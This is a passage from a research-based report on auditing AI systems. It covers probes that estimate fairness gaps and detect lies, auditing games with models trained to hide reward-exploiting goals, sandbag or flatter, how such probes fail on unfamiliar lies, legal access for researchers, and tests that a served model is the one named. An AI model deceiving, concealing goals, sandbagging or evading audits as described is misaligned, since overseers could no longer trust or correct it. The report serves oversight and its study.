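Each simulated auditor was a small neural network called a probe. The researchers trained it on cases where they knew the right answer and then tested it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The researchers then added the raw score or word probabilities, and after that the activations of the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. They increased the probe's computing capacity by making it larger. They ran every combination of access and size 64 times.

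Each level curve in the plot of the results joins combinations of resources that give the same accuracy, just as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. If one curve passes through both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", the auditor can make up for less access with more queries, or the reverse.

#### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups:

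Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the decision on application x (1 for an interview, 0 for a rejection), A is the applicant's group, and E means the average. The hiring software selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, so its gap is 0.09.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a range of gaps and had the probes estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. When the gap is 0.09, reducing the error by 0.10 can determine whether the audit is useful.

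Access beyond the model's outputs adds little because the gap between men and women is a difference in those outputs, and the auditor mainly needs more of them. If she simply compared 50 men's applications with 50 women's, chance would typically throw off her estimate of the gap by about 0.09, as much as the gap itself. With 2,500 of each, the typical error would be about 0.01.

#### Catching false answers

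The next task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. In the hiring example, the auditor submits an application from a woman the software would reject, and the vendor returns the result for a similar applicant who got an interview. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task.

Each probe's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

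Probes that saw only the final decision scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" doesn't show which application produced it. Access to the raw score behind the decision added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the application that later layers have lost. This brought the average to about 0.69, still far from reliable. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, extra data helped little.

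These figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers normally substituted an input that the model was similarly confident about. When they instead substituted the most similar input with the opposite result, an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

#### Detecting lies

For the last task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with open weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

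| Labelled replies for training | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

One hidden layer with 100 replies was slightly better than 3,000 replies without any hidden layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 replies, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

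The results behind these averages differed widely between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's model was also the only one where more data could make up for the missing layers. A regulator who based an access rule on a study of one model could therefore set the wrong rule for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Their performance was closest to chance when a model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question because the user had expressed a harmful purpose. On those lies, probes trained on 3,000 replies scored 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model. More training data generally made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of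 lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognize when a model had been instructed to lie, which does not help detect lies told for other reasons.

### Trading one resource for another

Suppose the vendor adds a chatbot that tells rejected applicants why the software turned them down, and an auditor has to find out whether it lies. She has 100 replies labelled honest or false and asks to see one hidden layer, but the vendor refuses. If the average results from the experiment apply to this chatbot, she could ask for 3,000 labelled replies instead, about thirty times as many, and expect an AUROC of 0.90. With the layer and her original 100 replies, she could have expected 0.92. If she needed 0.98, nothing tested in the experiment would make up for the refusal.

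The extra replies also create more work, because someone has to establish that the model would otherwise have answered correctly before labeling a reply as a lie. The auditor should therefore also ask to put the same questions to the model under neutral instructions.

To measure the fairness gap, the auditor can accept the vendor's refusal and ask for more queries and enough computing capacity to analyse them. The vendor reveals no secrets about the model's design, and she loses very little accuracy. If she suspects false answers and receives only decisions, extra queries won't help. She should insist on at least the raw scores, and on activations if she can get them. Nothing in the experiment made up for unfamiliar kinds of lie, since even the probe 25 times larger gained only 0.03. Training on a wider variety of lies might help, but Goyal and colleagues did not test that.

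This fits the doubts that Charnock and colleagues raise. An auditor can use more data to make up for having less access only when the model's outputs contain the evidence she needs, as they do for a fairness gap, and she has a realistic chance of finding the input that reveals it.

The exact rates should not go into a contract or a regulation. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. The third used real language models, but with openly available weights and replies from a benchmark. The auditors were simulated and, unlike human auditors, could not choose the next question based on the last answer. A better method might get more from the same resources, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve. The probes had at most 200,000 parameters, so "computing capacity" in this study is a poor guide to the computing power needed to test a frontier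 model. The study also leaves out access to training data and company documents.

### Games with a hidden fault

Auditing games come closer to a real investigation. One team trains a model to have a secret fault, and other teams try to discover it. In a 2025 game organized by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to hide this aim. Three of the four teams found the fault, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. Because only one team failed, the difference could be due to skill or luck rather than access. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

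*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game about models that hide their abilities. Auditors judged only one of five models correctly, and two once they could also train the models.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that could repeat the investigation. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

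With ordinary chat access, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The three best tools, all black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. White-box tools did worse. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on models trained more strongly not to confess, they were on average slightly worse than plain chat.

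An auditor can sometimes uncover a model's hidden behaviour from its outputs. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, did not help the auditing agent notice this. A tool that made the model write the user's messages did help, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models.

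These results weaken the claim that deeper access always makes a better audit, but they don't show that activations are useless. The agent often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a white-box tool pointed to competitive programming problems, which were directly related to the hidden fault, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A skilled human might have done better. The black-box tools also gave the agent more control over the input than a normal chat window does. An auditor who gives up white-box access should at least ask for that control.

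### Why companies refuse

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. Companies also treat much of the work behind the weights as a trade secret, including how they select training data and design the software around the model. A competitor could learn from either.

Even with black-box access, people have used a model's outputs to extract its training data or train an imitation, according to research cited by Goyal and colleagues. The probabilities a model assigns to words can also reveal its size and details of its architecture.

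Giving evaluators more access also creates security risks. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of attacks that worked on the model would help criminals. Evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Sharing training data or records of users' conversations could expose personal information. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and can delay a release.

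Casper and colleagues suggest that companies may also resist deeper access because it might expose poor performance or careless risk management, and so lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. Companies are less likely to state this reason publicly. Better security would not remove the objection, because audits are meant to expose such faults.

Auditors could leak secrets, but this risk is easy to overstate. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to competitors, since AI developers regularly hire from one another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely. Both groups want auditors to have more access, and neither gives figures on how often auditors leak secrets.

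### Giving access without giving away the model

A company can let auditors use white-box methods without handing over the weights, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Auditors send instructions to the company's servers, which run the analysis on the model and return the results. In one version, auditors first develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) recommends choosing tools, such as sandboxed environments and encrypted interfaces, to suit the level of access.

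Such interfaces are hard to design because harmless-looking requests can reveal a lot. According to Casper and colleagues, a small share of the weights would probably be safe to disclose, but certain products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. They propose letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate. Without an independent adjudicator, the developer could call any awkward request a security risk.

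Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company's offices. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them, from about 80 countries, to visit facilities in person. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarize documents too sensitive to share, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary. Working on site doesn't guarantee deep access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices in 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, but could not query the main model involved. A more ambitious version of on-site auditing is to embed evaluators in a company for longer.

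Secure computing could reduce how much the company and the auditor need to trust each other. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer where the company's model and the auditor's tests can run together without either party seeing the other's secrets. This would also stop the company from training its model on the test questions. But enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also say privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations.

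Companies already give deeper access to some testers they trust. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the safeguards work and their weaknesses. Companies rarely trust private auditors as much, and Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep restricting access unless the law requires more.

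Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and make them less reliant on the company's word. They judge that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

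## Access to records of what the system does in use

White-box access can show how the hiring software computes a score, but not what happens to the applicant afterwards. Recruiters may overrule the software for people they have met, and applicants may have learned which words raise their scores. An auditor who invents her own test applications has to guess at this, and her tests will miss anything she doesn't think of.

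With chatbots the problem is harder, because harm can depend on one person's state of mind and build up over weeks. Advice on skipping meals may be harmless to most readers but hurt someone with an eating disorder. Some harms are also too rare to show up in a small test. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 800 million users, that would be about 1.2 million people. A week's conversations from 500 random users would include, on average, fewer than one such person. Only OpenAI had the conversations, so outsiders could not check the estimate.

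### Which records would help

Five kinds of record would answer different questions about the supermarket's software and the chatbot that explains its rejections.

| Record | What an auditor could learn | What she still could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of versions and settings | Whether interview rates changed when the vendor replaced the model in March | Why a recruiter acted as she did |
| Conversations | Whether the chatbot gave applicants false reasons | What the applicants did next |
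| Decisions | How often recruiters overruled a score | Whether they were right to |
| Outcomes | Whether people with high scores did well in the job | How the rejected applicants would have done |
| Complaints | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Errors that the victims never noticed |

An auditor learns most from these records when she can link them, for example by matching a complaint to the software version that led to it. The audit trails Shneiderman wants would preserve those links, but even a company that keeps good records usually has no duty to show them to outsiders.

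### Gathering evidence without the company's help

Outsiders have therefore developed ways to collect their own evidence. The oldest is the paired test, which government economists invented to detect racial discrimination in housing, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap*. For example, a tester might submit pairs of job applications that are identical except that one lists a men's rugby club and the other a women's. If the women's versions consistently do worse over many pairs, that difference is the cause. The company's own records can seldom establish cause so clearly, because real applicants differ in many ways. But because the test changes only one detail, it can miss discrimination against real women based on other differences, such as career breaks. And if the tester sees only who gets an interview, she can't tell whether the software or the recruiter was at fault.

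A researcher can use a test account to play the part of a user over time. She might register as a 14-year-old, ask a chatbot about dieting every evening and record how its replies change. This can prove that the product gives dangerous advice to an account that appears to belong to a child, but it can't show how many children receive such advice, because the researcher wrote the child's side of the conversation.

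Scraping means using a program to copy what a website shows to the public. It provides large samples of real posts, but platforms have made these harder to collect. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, ended its free data feed for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Scraping is least useful for studying chatbots, since most conversations with them never appear in public.

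Researchers can study private use by asking people to donate their data. Volunteers install a browser extension that records what they see, or download their own chat history and send it in. These volunteers may not be typical users. Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's users have had a harmful conversation and are five times as likely as others to donate. Almost 5 per cent of donors would then have had a harmful conversation, and a researcher who did not correct for this would report a problem almost five times its real size. The bias may also run the other way, because people who feel ashamed of their conversations may not donate them. Companies can also obstruct the collection. In 2021, Facebook threatened the campaign group AlgorithmWatch over a project in which volunteers shared what Instagram showed them (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article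 40*).

### Gender Shades

The best-known outside audit needed no records from the companies. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The usual test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. The products' overall error rates were between 6 and 12 per cent, but the rates differed greatly between groups.

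*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, describes an August 2018 repeat of the test that added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product got wrong.

| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned women, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
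| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 |

These figures are too old to show how products on sale in 2026 perform, but they suggest that publishing audit results leads companies to reduce errors. The three companies named in the first audit cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, did about as badly as those three had at the start. The comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they might have been improving too.

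Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph. This was a fair point about the audit's limits, but it defended the product poorly because customers could buy it for either purpose. Formal portraits are also easier to analyse than security camera pictures. An auditor would have needed police records to find out how many innocent people the police had stopped because of a false match.

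### The legal risks of testing without permission

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the products as ordinary customers. Other outsiders have to break a company's rules to do their work, since terms of service often forbid false accounts, scraping or attempts to get around safeguards. The company can then sue for breach of contract, or it can close the researcher's account without going to court, which can end a study immediately. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was checking whether the generator would reproduce scenes from films.

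Laws against hacking are more frightening because they can carry prison sentences. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer "without authorization", and a company may argue that anyone who breaks its terms has lost authorization. Some companies have used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop auditors from collecting data, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination, and a federal court held that merely breaking a site's terms in this way would not be a crime under the Act. The ruling came from one trial court, and it did not stop companies from suing for breach of contract.

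American copyright law adds another risk because it forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI models for bias and other faults, but the government refused in October 2024.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Security researchers faced similar threats for decades, until many software companies promised not to sue people who reported bugs responsibly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies make two such promises to researchers who act in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly: not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and not to close their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher's prompts may look exactly like a criminal's. The paper suggested that universities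 or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, so that companies would not choose their own critics, and that anyone who lost an account should have an independent appeal.

More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. But even with a generous safe harbour, a company cannot promise that a researcher won't be prosecuted, and permission to test a chatbot does not include permission to see how other people use it.

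*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, covers what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. It proposes a standard report that states which system has the flaw, how to reproduce it and whom it might harm. It also proposes that companies run reporting programmes for every kind of flaw, including discrimination, and not only security holes. A central body would pass reports between companies, because a phrase that disables one chatbot's safeguards often works on others. The person who discovers such a phrase now has to find the right contact at each company and hope for an answer.

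Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. In 2024 Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for methods that defeat its safeguards across many topics. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that its clients can adopt. Rewards like Anthropic's direct outsiders towards flaws that a company already wants to find. Someone who discovers that a chatbot gives women worse career advice may not qualify for a reward and may have no obvious place to report the problem.

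### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It provides two routes to the data, which Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains to its applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

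Researchers apply directly to the company under Article 40(12) for data that anyone can see on its site. They need not belong to a university or live in the EU, but their work must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights.

For data that the public can't see, she applies under Article 40(4) to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides. That is usually Ireland's, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered when it published Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). To become a "vetted researcher", the applicant must show that she

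- belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests and has disclosed her funding;
- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- needs the data she has asked for, for the time she has asked for, to study systemic risks or what the platform does about them;
- will publish her results free of charge.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, arguing either that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The coordinator then decides whether to amend the request.

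The Act has no fixed list of what researchers receive, so applicants have to name records they have never seen. In a conference talk summarized in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS suggested asking how platforms profile users, which posts they flag as harmful and what they learn when they test new features. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help applicants, but Weller called these superficial.

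### What Article 40 has produced so far

The route to public data opened in 2023, and X was the first company fined over it. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling analysed the decision after American politicians released a copy. For the first five months X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications. It had three part-time employees assessing them and steered rejected applicants towards a paid service that offered the same data for at least $5,000 a month.

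Marsh and Seiling have an interest in the outcome. One works for AlgorithmWatch, whose own application to X failed, and the other coordinates a project that tracks such applications. But the figures come from the Commission's decision, which also contains the most useful ruling for other researchers, that a company may not use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. Eligible researchers don't need permission before they scrape, although a platform may block a scraper until its owner proves she is eligible.

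In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). X is also asking a court to overturn the fine, and the United States government has announced it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission has opened proceedings against other companies over public data and accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

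The route to private data opened only in October 2025 and has yielded much less. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September Weller said they had not approved any. The law professor Catalina Goanta and the computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi had already published an account of their rejection, *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), to help later applicants. Some delay is normal for a new procedure that involves sensitive data. But access depends on several rounds of questions from a regulator, and after almost a year the public had learned nothing through this route about how any platform works.

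AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI-written summary above the results. Only Google has those numbers, and outsiders could not get them by testing the system.

Article 40 will soon cover part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large search engine, and the extra duties are due to apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Researchers could then ask how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people use ChatGPT to chat, not to search the web, and that nobody yet knows whether the designation covers ordinary conversations. They argue that it could, because the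 Act also covers systems "related" to the designated service. If the Commission disagrees, researchers will have no right to the records that would show the most personal harms.

Article 40 does not cover the supermarket's hiring software because it is not a platform with 45 million users. The EU's AI Act does regulate hiring software, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* criticizes the Act for giving researchers and campaigners no access to data. In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded in September that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing even social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

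### Privacy is a real constraint

Platforms opposed Article 40 by arguing that researchers would be careless with sensitive data. Weller noted that the same companies sell data. The objection may be self-serving, but the danger exists, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and mention relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part in research.

Removing names from the records is not enough to protect users' privacy. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A long conversation with a chatbot would reveal far more about a person than searches do.

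Privacy rules can also reduce the evidence that exists. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), issued by the EU's data-protection authorities, recommend that platforms reduce risks by collecting and keeping less personal data. An auditor reconstructing a failure would want them to keep more. A sensible compromise is to delete most records on a schedule but preserve those linked to a complaint or an accident.

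### When nobody has recorded race or sex

To check whether software treats two groups fairly, an auditor must know who belongs to each. Many companies avoid collecting this information so that nobody can accuse them of using it, and European law restricts the use of data on race. As a result, hiring software may disadvantage black applicants without anyone being able to calculate by how much.

The simplest remedy is to ask applicants to state their race and sex voluntarily and keep the answers away from recruiters. Some will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. Auditors can instead guess a person's sex from a first name, or estimate race from a surname and neighbourhood. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and make the software look fairer than it is. If the guesses are wrong for a share *e* of each group, the groups are equal in size and the mistakes are unrelated to the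 scores, then

measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap

The software really selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. If one in five of the auditor's guesses about applicants' sex is wrong, she will measure 28.2 per cent for the applicants she labels men and 22.8 per cent for those she labels women. The ratio becomes 0.81, and the software passes. If she knows the error rate, she can divide the measured gap of 5.4 points by 0.6 to recover the true gap of 9 points. To learn the error rate, she needs at least a sample of applicants whose sex she knows for certain.

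### Using the records without exposing people

One partial remedy is a secure room, physical or online, where researchers can analyse the records but not take them away. Staff release results only after checking that they identify nobody. An auditor can read individual conversations there, which she must do to recognize a harm that nobody has defined in advance. The arrangement is slow and expensive, and if the company runs the room it can see what she is looking for, so an independent host would be better.

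An auditor who needs only totals can query the company's database and receive counts instead of individual records, but counts can still reveal information about individuals. If she asks how many women at one branch got an interview, then asks again leaving out a particular applicant, the difference between the two counts shows whether that applicant got one.

Adding random noise to each answer prevents this. The standard guarantee, differential privacy, compares a database D with a database D′ that lacks one person's record. For any set of possible answers S, the noisy procedure M must satisfy

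P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any answer at most about 11 per cent more likely, so an observer learns almost nothing about that person. A common method achieves this by changing each count by 10 on average. Among 5,000 female applicants, an error of 10 moves the interview rate by only 0.2 percentage points. At a branch with 20 female applicants, it makes the answer useless. Every further question about the same people also uses up some of their protection, so the auditor can't simply ask again and average the answers.

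Adding noise therefore works for comparing men and women across the whole chain, but not for finding harm to a small group, such as deaf applicants at a few branches. The auditor needs the secure room for that. Neither method protects her from bad data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that usage figures it had given researchers left out about half of its American users. An outside researcher noticed only because the figures did not match a report that Facebook had published separately.

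## Whether the system tested is the system in use

In the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. It ran the test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, and *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the results for NPR. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the NPR story. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

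Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their work through Claude's API, the interface programmers use to build products on a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's answers on the API and on the web and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is right in principle. Visitors to its website get the model together with Anthropic's instructions, so a test that leaves these out is a test of a different system. But Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing, although it was best placed to find out. The testers were right to compare the two versions, but they did so internally, and "comparable" could mean that the versions had similar error rates while getting different questions wrong. Their result could also go out of date. Anthropic said it had recently changed the website's default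 instructions to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice.

The same problem came up in 2024, when about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others rated half of the answers from five AI models as inaccurate. The organizers had also queried the models through developer interfaces, and acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots.

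### How the two come apart

A company can change a chatbot's standing instructions in minutes without retraining the model. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Examining Grok's weights the day before would not have warned an auditor of any of these changes.

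When a model's weights are public, many companies can offer it under the same name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists ways these services differ, including their safety filters, how much text they accept at once, and whether they quantize the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save money. An audit of one company's version may therefore be wrong about another's.

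Customers make changes too. One supermarket chain might set the hiring software to favour people who can work on Sundays, and another might train it further on the chain's past hiring decisions. Either change could alter the gap between men and women, and an audit of the vendor's standard version would cover neither.

Companies also update models without telling anyone. To find out how often, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They asked for one word or part of a word in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything, because a request may run on a different chip or alongside different traffic. The researchers therefore averaged the logarithm of each candidate's probability over 24 readings and compared it with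 the average over the next 24:

S = (1/n) × Σ | average before − average after |

where n is the number of candidates. They recorded a suspected change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that service.

They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. None affected the 19 OpenAI services in the study. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

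Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year per service at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the checks need. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses inputs for which two replies are almost equally likely, so that a small change in the model changes which reply it gives. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods. Either method can alert an auditor to a change, but the auditor still has to find out whether the company retrained the model or merely bought new chips, and whether the change did any harm.

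### Checking that a service runs the model it names

An alarm for changes is no help if the service was running the wrong model from the start. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for this that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model, called the reference, and gives it and the service the same prompts. In the researchers' simulations these were 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue, each about ten times. She then counts the positions at which two continuations of the same snippet have the same word or part of a word, and calculates

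distance = average matches within the reference + average matches within the service − 2 × average matches between them

Suppose two continuations from the reference match at 12 positions on average, and so do two from the service. If the service runs the same model, a continuation from each should also match at about 12, which makes the distance 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If a continuation from each matches at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the auditor can pool all the continuations, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the splits give a distance as large as the real one, she concludes that the service differs from the reference. In simulations, the test typically caught altered models 77 per cent of the time.

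Other researchers have examined resellers, which pass customers' requests to a developer's model and can save money by secretly sending them to a cheaper model instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers, which sell access in countries where the developers do not. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested services on six reseller platforms.

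| Study | Services tested | Compared with | Number that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 services offering Meta's Llama models | The weights Meta published | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 from three unofficial resellers | The developers' own services | 11, and 3 more deviated substantially |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 from six reseller platforms | A reference service for each model | 7 |

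These counts show that an outside tester needs to know where her answers come from, but not how common substitution is, because none comes from a random sample of the market. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had used unofficial resellers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Some resellers' versions scored almost twice as high as the official model for harmfulness, and others scored lower. An auditor who tested a model's safety through such a reseller could fail a safe model or pass a dangerous one.

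### Honest differences and partial substitution

A service can differ from the reference even when its provider is honest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider, because its software ran the model differently. Fang and colleagues then varied the instructions, the randomness of the wording and whether the model received extra documents across five models. The 2024 test caught all 60 substitutions but also flagged 29 of 30 services that were running the right model. So although the 11 Llama services produced different output from Meta's weights, their providers did not necessarily cheat.

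Fang and colleagues' own test uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, to which the model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models do not share. Questions such as the height of Everest are too easy, because every good model answers them correctly, and a model asked the height of a very obscure hill may give a different figure each time. The auditor collects a few hundred suitable answers from the reference service, repeats the questions to see how often the answers change, and sets an allowance above that rate. A reseller fails if its answers differ from the reference answers more often than the allowance permits. The reference version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 1.3 per cent of questions. One reseller's version differed from it on 2.7 per cent and passed, while another's differed on 43.8 per cent.

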